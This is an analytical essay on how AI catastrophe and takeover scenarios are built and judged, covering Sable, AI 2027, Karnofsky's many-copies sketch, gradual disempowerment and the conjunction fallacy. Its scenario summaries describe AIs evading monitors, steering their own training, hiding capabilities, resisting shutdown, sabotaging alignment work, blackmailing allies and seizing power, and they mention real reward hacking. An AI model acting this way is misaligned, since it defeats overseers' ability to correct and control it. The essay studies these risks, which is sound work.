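# Concrete failure scenarios for advanced AI: how they are built, judged and used as evidence

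## What is an AI failure scenario, and what is it meant to show?

An AI failure scenario is a step-by-step account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Researchers, journalists and security analysts write these scenarios, which range in length from a paragraph to much of a book. The subject belongs partly to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and partly to the older practices of forecasting and contingency planning.

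Most scenarios begin as answers to someone who hears a warning that AI may destroy humanity and asks how. Some people who give the warning respond with a story. Others decline to, on the ground that nobody can foresee what a far more capable mind would do. This exchange took place publicly in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic, declaring that the people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, agreed and put the chance of this within ten years above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) answered the question with a sketch in which a rogue system evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown and then attacks infrastructure or develops weapons. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, collected five answers in the Australian Human Rights Institute's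 *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (2026). The first was "We'll never know", which Walsh finds an annoying catch-22.

Both kinds of answer are uncomfortable to defend, because a critic can challenge each step of a story but has nothing to examine in a refusal to give one. It is hard to say which is better without first settling what a good story of this kind would establish.

### Scenarios, forecasts, threat models and arguments

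A forecast gives a probability or a date for an event and need not explain how the event would come about. Hubinger's "more than 10%", for example, includes no steps. A scenario describes the steps, often without giving a probability or date. A threat model is a general account of what could cause harm and how, without a full story. The two broad paths that Axios describes, people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it, are threat models, and each covers many possible scenarios.

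A general argument is different again, because it runs from premises to a conclusion about a whole class of systems. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the usual one in five steps:

1. It is hard to specify what people really want from an AI, as King Midas found with his wish for gold.
2. Whatever an AI's final goal, certain intermediate goals will serve it, among them staying in operation and acquiring resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
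3. An AI that can improve its own intelligence may pass human ability quickly.
4. People who notice that the goal is wrong and try to correct it will meet resistance, since an AI that they have shut down or altered cannot achieve its original goal.
5. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion would win that contest.

None of the argument's five premises specifies a date, place or weapon. Showing that a particular plot would fail at one step therefore doesn't refute any of them, and a gripping plot doesn't make a false premise true.

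Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates the argument from the scenario. Its first part lays out the logical case and its second tells a story of takeover, according to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*. *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, also lists disaster scenarios separately from the arguments for each. However, its leading "scenario" is really a threat model, because it is general enough to cover fast and slow versions and many different routes. In it, AI systems with goals of their own come to outperform people, take control, and bring about a future that people would not choose. The same page lists a shortage of concrete scenarios that seem plausible and realistic among the general objections to AI risk, though the strength of this objection is much disputed.

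### Possible, probable, worth preparing for

People use scenarios to support three different claims: that an outcome is possible, that it is probable, and that it is worth preparing for. Showing that an outcome is possible does not establish the other two claims. For example, a washing-machine hose can burst on the first day of a family's holiday, and the water can run for two weeks and bring down the ceiling of the flat below. Each step follows from the one before, so the story shows that such a flood is possible. It does not show how many holidays end this way, and more detail about the hose would not help. Estimating that requires a count of burst hoses, or a substitute for one.

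Suppose the count came to one flood in 5,000 holidays. The flood is then improbable, but if it would cause £20,000 of damage, turning off the tap before leaving saves £4 per holiday on average, which is worth ten seconds' work. So an outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is improbable.

The claim that something is possible is modest, but one sound scenario is enough to refute the view that AI could not wipe out humanity. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes a study that Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, built on this logic. His team of three began with the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, they found, some people would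 probably survive. They judged pandemics a plausible threat, although a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. They concluded that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, but not completely out of the question.

The team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and deliberately left aside whether it would try. The probability of an AI doing so depends on both, so nobody can estimate it from this result alone.

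Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are. Planners choose cases that are plausible, would be consequential and require preparation, such as a crisis over Taiwan. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) in the same way.

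This is probably the easiest use of a scenario to defend, but it still depends on probability. The word "plausible" sets a rough lower bound, without which any sufficiently awful story would justify spending on preparation. Preparation must also make a difference. Sarma and colleagues remark that a decision-maker who is given a forecast of a 20% chance learns little about whether a particular action would change that chance. Anyone who says a scenario is worth preparing for should therefore estimate, at least roughly, how much harm the preparation would avert and what it would cost.

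Governments have to make that estimate from poor data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### Takeover, misalignment, catastrophe, extinction

A scenario's outcome matters a good deal, but people describe outcomes carelessly. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Specialists are not much more careful. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics and proponents alike use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably.

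A misaligned AI pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. Misalignment is a property of a system, and in a weak system it may cause only annoyance. An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against people's will. Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

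Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people might recover control. They propose three degrees instead, ranked by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

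A catastrophe is harm on a vast scale, from which humanity may still recover. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to use "existential" only for extinction, since that is what most of the debate is about. But this narrower usage excludes a future in which humanity survives indefinitely under the rule of machines. A commenter on *On thinking about AI risks concretely* complains that such permanent disempowerment sometimes counts as doom and sometimes does not, which makes people's stated probabilities of doom less meaningful.

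Scenarios for these endpoints need different steps. A catastrophe through misuse requires a malicious person, an AI that helps, and safeguards that fail. The AI need not be misaligned, since it may be doing exactly what its user asked. A takeover by a misaligned AI requires that the system escape correction and then gain power over armies, economies or governments, but it doesn't require anyone to die. Extinction requires the death of every group of people, including the most remote, which is why Vermeer's team found it so much harder to bring about than a global catastrophe.

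This last calculation changes if the AI takes control first. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, argues that an AI already in control would need neither speed nor a special weapon. It argues that historical genocides show that whoever controls a population can destroy it with simple means, and that an AI with permanent control could take as long as it liked. This seems right as far as it goes. Vermeer has doubts because humans are numerous, dispersed and adaptable, but those traits are obstacles to an attack on a humanity that still governs itself.

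But the reply does not remove the difficulty, because the story must now explain both how the takeover happened and why an AI that had nothing more to fear from people would want them dead. The second explanation is needed because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says, even an irreversible loss of control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

### The probability needed

Disputes over scenarios soon turn into disputes over numbers. A few rules cover most of these disputes, and the rules are easiest to see by counting. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures (every figure here is invented). In 40 of them, some company builds a misaligned AI that can act on its own for long periods (event A). In 10 of those 40, an AI escapes its makers' control (event B).

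**Conditional probability**, written P(B | A), is the probability that B is true, supposing that A is true. The probability of an escape, given that a company has built such a system, is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

**Conjunction** is the claim that several things all happen. Its probability is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.

A conjunction can never be more probable than any one of its parts, because each added condition either rules out some futures or leaves the count unchanged. In the multiplication, the second factor has to be the probability of the second condition given the first. Suppose that an AI also escapes through a malfunction in 2 of the other 60 futures. The overall probability of an escape is then 12%, and multiplying 0.40 by 0.12 would give 4.8%, less than half the correct 10%.

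**Disjunction** is the claim that at least one of several things happens:

P(C or D) = P(C) + P(D) − P(C and D).

If an escaped AI causes a catastrophe in 6 futures, human misuse causes a catastrophe in 5, and both happen in one of those futures, then catastrophe occurs in 6 + 5 − 1 = 10 futures. We subtract 1 because the future with both was counted twice. The probability that at least one of several scenarios happens is never lower than the probability of any one of them.

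Walsh orders the five answers roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable. That can be right only if "We'll never know" means that AI kills everyone by a route no human could have thought of. It is then a separate possibility from the other four, and may well be the least probable of the five. If it means that AI kills everyone by any route at all, it includes all the precise scenarios further down the list, so by the rules above it cannot be less probable than any of them.

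**Bayes' rule** tells how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true against the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 10 out of 100 possible futures end in catastrophe, the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 9. Suppose an AI sabotages a safety test early on in 60% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 20% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing this sabotage raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. We can check this by counting futures. Sabotage occurs in 6 of the 10 that end in catastrophe and 18 of the other 90, and 6 out of 24 is a quarter. If the early years pass without sabotage, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, and the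 odds fall to 1 to 18, a probability of a little over 5%.

If a gifted writer could produce an equally convincing story of AI catastrophe whether or not the danger were real, the story's existence is evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, and it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. The story can still usefully show readers that a step they had dismissed as impossible is possible.

### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

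AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, have improved fast. In December 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take people nearly five hours, as Sarma and colleagues report. A year later, the leading agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved one of the seven most challenging problems in mathematics, as Walsh mentions, and Axios refers to recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, there is growing evidence of capabilities that could undermine human control, and some systems have used them in certain situations, but they remain insufficient for a loss of control. Axios reaches the same conclusion,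 but both cite the International AI Safety Report, so they are not independent, and the report's 2026 edition came out in February, before the latest models. No catastrophe on the scale that these scenarios describe has occurred, but this is weak evidence of safety. If AI has so far lacked the means to cause one, people who expect later systems to be dangerous and people who do not would both have predicted no catastrophe in 2026, so its absence barely favours either view.

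## How are these scenarios built, and what makes one plausible?

A complete story of AI takeover has six parts: what the AI can do, what it aims at, how it gets its opportunity, how it gains power, why people and other AIs fail to stop it, and how things end. Each part is needed to explain the takeover. For example, a highly capable AI is no threat if its aims conflict with nobody's, and if it has both the ability and the motive to take over, effective controls may still contain it. Authors fill in the parts very differently, and a story usually depends mainly on one or two of them.

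### Sable

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell a story about Sable, an AI trained by a fictional company called Galvanic. AI in Context, which made a 40-minute video version, lists the story's main assumptions, with quotations from the book, in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable has a long-term memory, and it thinks better the more machines it runs on. It reasons mostly in long strings of numbers instead of words. In one sixteen-hour run on 200,000 chips, it produces over a trillion of these strings. Even if each string held no more than one English word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to get through them.

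That run gives Sable its opportunity. Galvanic has given Sable a large set of mathematical problems, and has trained it against escaping with half a dozen tricks that worked on earlier models. But as Sable accumulates thoughts about how to think, its reasoning drifts into something like a new language, and the trick meant to raise the alarm fails. Sable knows that the next day's training will strengthen whatever thoughts contributed to its answers, so it adds the thoughts it wants later copies to have to its reasoning. It also holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because the proof would attract attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller version of the model with one that suits them, and Sable builds a specialist AI for biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves. By the end, humanity is extinct and a superintelligence,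 an AI far more intelligent than any human, is boiling the oceans to cool its machines.

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains several choices behind the book's story about an AI called Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable odd aims because they expect real AIs to have weird and unintended preferences, and they made Galvanic, the company that builds it, fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge. *Why did you pick this setup?* says that the opening is plausible and easy to write, and that a later starting date would have needed more invented history. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says that they deliberately kept the middle of the story slow. They could have had Galvanic simply tell Sable to improve itself and gone straight from the opening to the end. According to *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, no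 other AI is as capable partly because they expect one system to cross some threshold ahead of the rest, and partly because rival factions of AIs would clutter the plot.

Some features of the story are therefore there for the reader's convenience and aren't claims about the world. The absence of rivals is harder to classify, because the plot needs it and the authors also forecast it. *One Extinction Scenario* states plainly that the story is not a prediction.

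### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by contrast, is a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote it period by period, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and wrote another the same way.

For 2025 and 2026, *AI 2027* mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 the AIs in the story speed up AI research itself, so extending those trends is no longer enough. For each later milestone, *AI 2027* estimates how long people alone would take to reach it, then shortens that time to allow for the AIs' help. In the story, an AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, and in December one is much better than any human at every mental task, though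 a pace up to about five times slower or faster was also considered plausible. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people role-played the crisis, and on comments from over 100 readers. After publication, the AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good rival scenario, according to its *About Us* page.

The central AI, Agent-4, belongs to a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks, and can separate honest answers from honest-looking ones only on a narrow range of checkable questions. As a result, the AI develops a messy set of drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It does not need to escape, because OpenBrain already relies on it for cybersecurity and for designing the next model, Agent-5,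 which Agent-4 plans to align to itself.

OpenBrain's researchers do catch it. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add noise to its internal workings, as if it had been sabotaging them, and probes suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a pause could let China take the lead. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to pause. In the "race" ending, they continue, and in 2030 the AI that has ended up in control kills everyone. In the other ending, as Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* summarises it, the government slows research and spends more on alignment, and the superintelligence becomes an adviser to the President.

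AI 2027's authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible. They then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and they stress that they do not recommend it as a plan. The second ending is useful because Agent-4 has the same abilities and aims at the fork in both, so readers can see that the authors think the outcome depends on a decision by a handful of people.

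AI 2027's method supports some parts of its story much better than others. Trends in computing power are decent evidence about what AIs will be able to do, but there is no comparable trend for predicting Agent-4's goals. AI 2027 compares its guesses about Agent-4's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on MIRI's website, criticizes the story as unrealistically smooth. Strange and disruptive events will probably occur, but any particular one is improbable, so a writer who wants the single most likely story leaves them all out. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same choice in their Sable story, and call the result more plausible and "thus less realistic".

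*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, avoids the trade-off by not choosing a single most likely story. It starts from two main variables: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor or many control it. From these and some lesser factors, it develops five scenarios with two endings each, and it lists the assumptions behind each scenario.

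### Human-level AIs in large numbers

Sable and Agent-4's successors win because they far outthink people. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, that an AI takeover doesn't require this. Training a large AI takes vastly more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system already has the machines to run a great many copies:

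copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year.

Karnofsky estimates that there would be several hundred million copies, using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036. That is over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more machines and find ways to run more copies on each machine, until there were billions.

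In Karnofsky's sketch, the AIs are vulnerable because people can switch off the servers they run on. They therefore mostly behave well while companies install them throughout the economy, until they can secure an "AI headquarters", meaning property and machines that nobody can easily shut down. They might persuade or blackmail human allies into renting it. They might also falsify what a company sees of its own servers. The sketch is modelled on a revolution, in which people avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and rise up when they have a chance of winning together.

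A scenario that relies on many AI copies is easier to believe than one that relies on superhuman genius, but the number of copies overstates what they could do. AI 2027 describes a comparable workforce of 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think at 50 times human speed and are equivalent to 15 million researchers. They speed up progress on algorithms only about fifty-fold because they run short of computing power for experiments. Copies building weapons and factories would presumably face other shortages.

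The bigger gap is the AIs' motive. Karnofsky stipulates that the AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and leaves the reason to later essays. Like Vermeer's result on extinction, the argument supports a conditional claim, that human-level AIs could win if enough of them tried together.

### No seizure of power

In accounts of gradual disempowerment, people lose control without anyone having to intend it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their argument before criticising it. In the scenario it describes, AI systems overtake human experts in one field after another. They replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions, so the economy depends less on humans. AI-generated material comes to dominate culture. Governments that run on AI become more effective and less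 democratic. Eventually institutions no longer serve human interests, and people have no practical way to make them do so. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's version, also from 2025, moderate harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until a weakened society collapses.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes a story of this type that ends in mass death. People befriend their robots, and some countries grant the robots legal rights. From 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon become the main producers and consumers and outnumber human voters. Solar panels earn more than crops, so owners cover farmland with them. Humans protest, but they no longer have economic or political power, and most starve.

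The AIs in these accounts can have ordinary aims, and people give them their opportunities and power. An account's plausibility then depends almost entirely on the explanation for why nobody intervenes. For Sable, a few bad decisions at one company are enough, but a gradual scenario needs an explanation that holds for years and in every country that matters.

### Sorting by intent and by mechanism

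The starvation story is one of five that Critch and Tsimerman use to illustrate a classification of futures in which all or almost all humans die. The categories are unintended deaths and deaths intended by a state, some other institution, a few individuals or an AI. A scenario that fits more than one category goes into the earliest on that list. An intention to kill only some people counts if nearly everyone dies as a result. In the story about states, automated defences escalate border incidents into a world war. Robotics companies fight governments in the institutional story, and terrorists rehearse in simulated worlds in the one about individuals. In the AI story, a pair of AIs win a war with the help of human allies and later kill the survivors.

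The scheme covers every killing, since each is either intended or not. This makes it useful for checking whether a possibility has been forgotten, but it doesn't show how probable any of them is. It also obscures much of the causation. The Sable scenario and the race ending of AI 2027 both count as killings that an AI intended, although Galvanic's negligence is a major cause in the first and the contest with China is in the second. The scheme has no place for a future in which people live on under the permanent rule of machines, because it classifies only killings.

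Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, order their pathways by mechanism. They distinguish four ways for trouble to begin: a misaligned AI acts on its own, people misuse an AI, an organisation fails, or competition leads companies to deploy unsafe systems. From there a typical route to the worst outcomes runs through these stages:

1. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
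2. The effects spread on a large scale.
3. Attempts to intervene fail.
4. A catastrophe engulfs civilisation.
5. Efforts to preserve or rebuild what is left fail too.
6. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses either a viable civilisation or its influence over the future.

Gradual disempowerment has a shorter chain, in which authority passes to AI systems, people lose meaningful influence, and the means of getting it back disappear. Sienicki and Sienicki require a separate argument for each transition, because evidence for one does not support the others. They assign no probabilities. The separate stage for recovery is probably the most useful part of the scheme, because writers can easily describe how civilisation falls and forget to explain why nobody rebuilds it.

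### Four tests of plausibility

A scenario can have all its parts and still be implausible. The constructions above suggest four checks: whether each step is physically feasible, whether it has a precedent, whether opponents respond as real ones would, and whether the conclusion still holds if a step is removed.

Physical feasibility is the easiest of these to satisfy. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call Sable's final chapter their best guess at what physics permits. The technologies they list range from artificial ribosomes (the protein factories of cells), which researchers are already trying to make, to computers the size of stars. They admit that the specific devices are speculative. Physics permits many things that never happen, so this criterion excludes little until a story has a timetable. In AI 2027, which has one, the superintelligence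 has to build enough factories and solar panels to cover prairies and icecaps between December 2027 and mid-2030. Whether anyone could do that in two and a half years depends on mines, transport and construction.

The Sable story has more precedent than one might expect. Sable steers its own training, and Anthropic's Claude tried something similar, though much cruder, in 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite related experiments, as well as OpenAI models that hacked a grading system to raise their scores. The human carelessness in the story has precedent too. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that people once gave assurances that nobody would be foolish enough to connect a clever AI to the internet.

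The precedents are weaker for a single AI that leaves all others behind. Yudkowsky and Soares mention ChatGPT, which had no equal when it appeared, but they acknowledge that its rivals caught up. A takeover needs a lead that lasts until the takeover is complete. They answer that a small difference can be decisive, as in a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron yields 0.98 new neutrons and explodes if each yields 1.02. Whether intelligence has such a threshold is disputed. They present the idea as a best guess, and their main evidence is one example, the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

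A harder test is whether opponents respond. Everyone who stands to lose should try to avoid losing, using whatever tools the story has given them by then. AI 2027 does fairly well here up to the committee's decision. Researchers gather evidence, an insider leaks it, Congress issues subpoenas, and officials prepare an emergency shutdown of data centres. Sable's main early opponent, Galvanic, ignores warning signs, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this carelessness is one of their story's weakest points.

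They argue that it hardly matters, since a more careful company would slip up later with a smarter AI. This argument applies the last test, which is to remove a step and see whether the conclusion still holds. AI in Context came close to running that test as an experiment. Its video replaces Sable's single vast mind and wordless reasoning with many copies of something like a scaled-up current model. AI in Context concludes that the danger may not require a major breakthrough in design. That is a fair inference, but the test depends on how strictly a person applies it, and an author who wants a particular ending can usually find another way to reach it.

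In Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable scenario, the one essential step is that somebody keeps building more powerful AIs without knowing how to align them. They agree that a company willing to back off at the first few warnings could avoid killing everyone itself. Their argument that nobody knows how to align such an AI is part of the general argument in the first part of the book, on which they say their case ultimately rests. Readers who already accept that general argument hardly need the Sable scenario, which gives those who reject it little reason to change their minds.

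### Do the defenders stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made the most detailed use of the test of whether opponents respond. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin objects that in the race ending the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, even though medicine in the story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2027 and whether it would be dangerous by default.

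Buterin works this out for the biological attack that kills most people in the race ending. Cleaner air might cut a disease's transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by 3, and a modest boost to immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that to one or fewer, so the outbreak stops growing. The factors multiply only if nearly everyone adopts all three measures and their effects do not overlap, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles. But Buterin's argument does not require a perfect defence, because a good chance that the attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and could lose it.

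Buterin argues that the world's second-strongest AI could install all this by 2030. If the strongest can turn fields and forests into factories by then, the next one down can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors. These defences would protect more than a few enthusiasts only if the leading AI does not control all the local forces responsible for physical security, cannot hack every defence at once, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Buterin is more hopeful about preventing hacking than most specialists, because he thinks developers with excellent AI could find the flaws in their software before releasing it.

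Karnofsky's essay is older than Buterin's post but contains the natural reply to it, that a balance of power among AIs protects people only if the AIs are on different sides. If they all want something other than what humans want and are willing to cooperate, the second-strongest AI won't defend people against the strongest, and the outcome depends on the strength of all the AIs against that of all the humans. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise think that several AIs would leave nothing for people unless one of them already cared about us. They accept that the world could prepare, and in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* they suggest checks at DNA-synthesis laboratories and a major effort on cybersecurity, but they think extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course.

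So the disagreement is largely about whether people could trust defences that AIs had built for them. An air filter can't turn against its users on its own, but the AI that designed its software might have left a back door, as Karnofsky imagines AIs doing with robots. Buterin's argument would require people to be able to check the AIs' work, and he does call for mathematically verified code and hardware that people can inspect.

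Buterin seems right about the story as written. Kokotajlo and colleagues have the attacker's technology outpace the defenders' in years when the same advances should be helping the defenders too. This weakens the step to extinction more than it weakens the takeover. An AI that already ruled the world would not need a sudden attack, as the Existential Risk Observatory argued in reply to RAND. The defences would have to work earlier, while there were still police forces, armies and data centres that the leading AI did not control.

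### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related criticism of gradual scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe how AI would erode people's power, but they include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the social mechanisms through which people might resist, so society heads for disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this hard to reconcile with history. People respond to what they think is happening, whether or not they are right. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. The expectation that AI will push people aside could likewise create coalitions and political demands well before it comes true. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social rupture that the approach of powerful AI sets off before the AI arrives.

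A defender can reply that people may resist and still lose. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people do protest, some of them violently, but only once they no longer have the wealth or votes for protest to work. This partly explains why resistance fails, but not why people didn't resist earlier, when they still had both. The story's explanation for those years is mainly that the robots are likeable and the economy is growing.

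The defender has a stronger reply in Jedlička's own list of neglected mechanisms, which includes attachment and lock-in (the tendency of a choice to become hard to reverse) as well as resistance. People who had grown fond of their AI systems, or whose hospitals and tax offices could no longer run without them, might well defend the arrangement against those who wanted to end it. The critique therefore makes a smooth and uncontested decline less believable without making a bad outcome much less likely. Jedlička faults the gradual accounts for discounting major social conflict, so a version that met the objection would need to include the backlash and its outcome.

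## How does a detailed story change our sense of how likely something is?

A story in which people fight their AI systems and lose is easier to believe than a bare statement that they lose, but it can't be more probable, because the statement covers that story and every other way of losing. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how detail can make an event seem more likely than it is, mostly with very short stories about everyday matters. Their results help explain why AI scenarios are persuasive. But they have also found that people neglect possibilities nobody has mentioned, which lowers their estimates instead of raising them.

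### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In the best-known experiment, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student who had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent of the students chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a conjunction more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman think people judge by how well each description matches their picture of Linda, and feminism improves the match.

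The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman reworded the option for a new group as a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement. In this group, 57% still rated the conjunction more likely. When another group was asked which option they would bet on to win $10, 56% picked the conjunction. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error.

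A scenario is a chain of events rather than a character sketch like Linda's, so a closer test is one that Tversky and Kahneman ran in July 1982 with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Students made the same mistake about a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people in North America. They put its probability at 2.2%, but at 3.1% when the question specified that an earthquake in California would cause it.

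No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one of the questions. The mention of Poland may also have helped analysts who had not thought of an invasion, since it showed them a way a diplomatic break could happen, and they could sensibly raise their estimate of one. In that case, 0.47% might be about right and 0.14% much too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. Neither event happened in 1983, which is almost no evidence about probabilities this small. Tversky and Kahneman think people overestimate events that fit a mental picture, underestimate events that don't, or do both.

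Details are most persuasive when they seem to explain something. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked whether he was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to an unrelated man, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Their explanation is that people find it natural to ask how probable an effect is given its cause. That probability is usually higher than the probability of cause and effect together, and it pulls up people's estimate of the latter.

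Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. In another problem, the police are investigating a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling. Among students asked about the possibility that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When other students read that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, 50% ranked that as more likely than drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely on its own, and would not have occurred to people unprompted. AI 2027 includes such a motive when Agent-4 sabotages alignment research so that it can align its successor to itself. Most readers would not have thought of this motive, and it makes the rest of the plot easier to believe, even though it is one more thing that has to be true.

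People make this error much less often when they are asked for a number of people instead of a percentage. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in the survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, and 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did. The rate fell to 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55 before estimating the combined group.

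### Imagining is enough

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had. Those who imagined Carter winning rated a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, though they did not predict a better season record. Asking some students to also explain the event they had imagined made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can bring it to mind, which psychologists call the availability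 heuristic.

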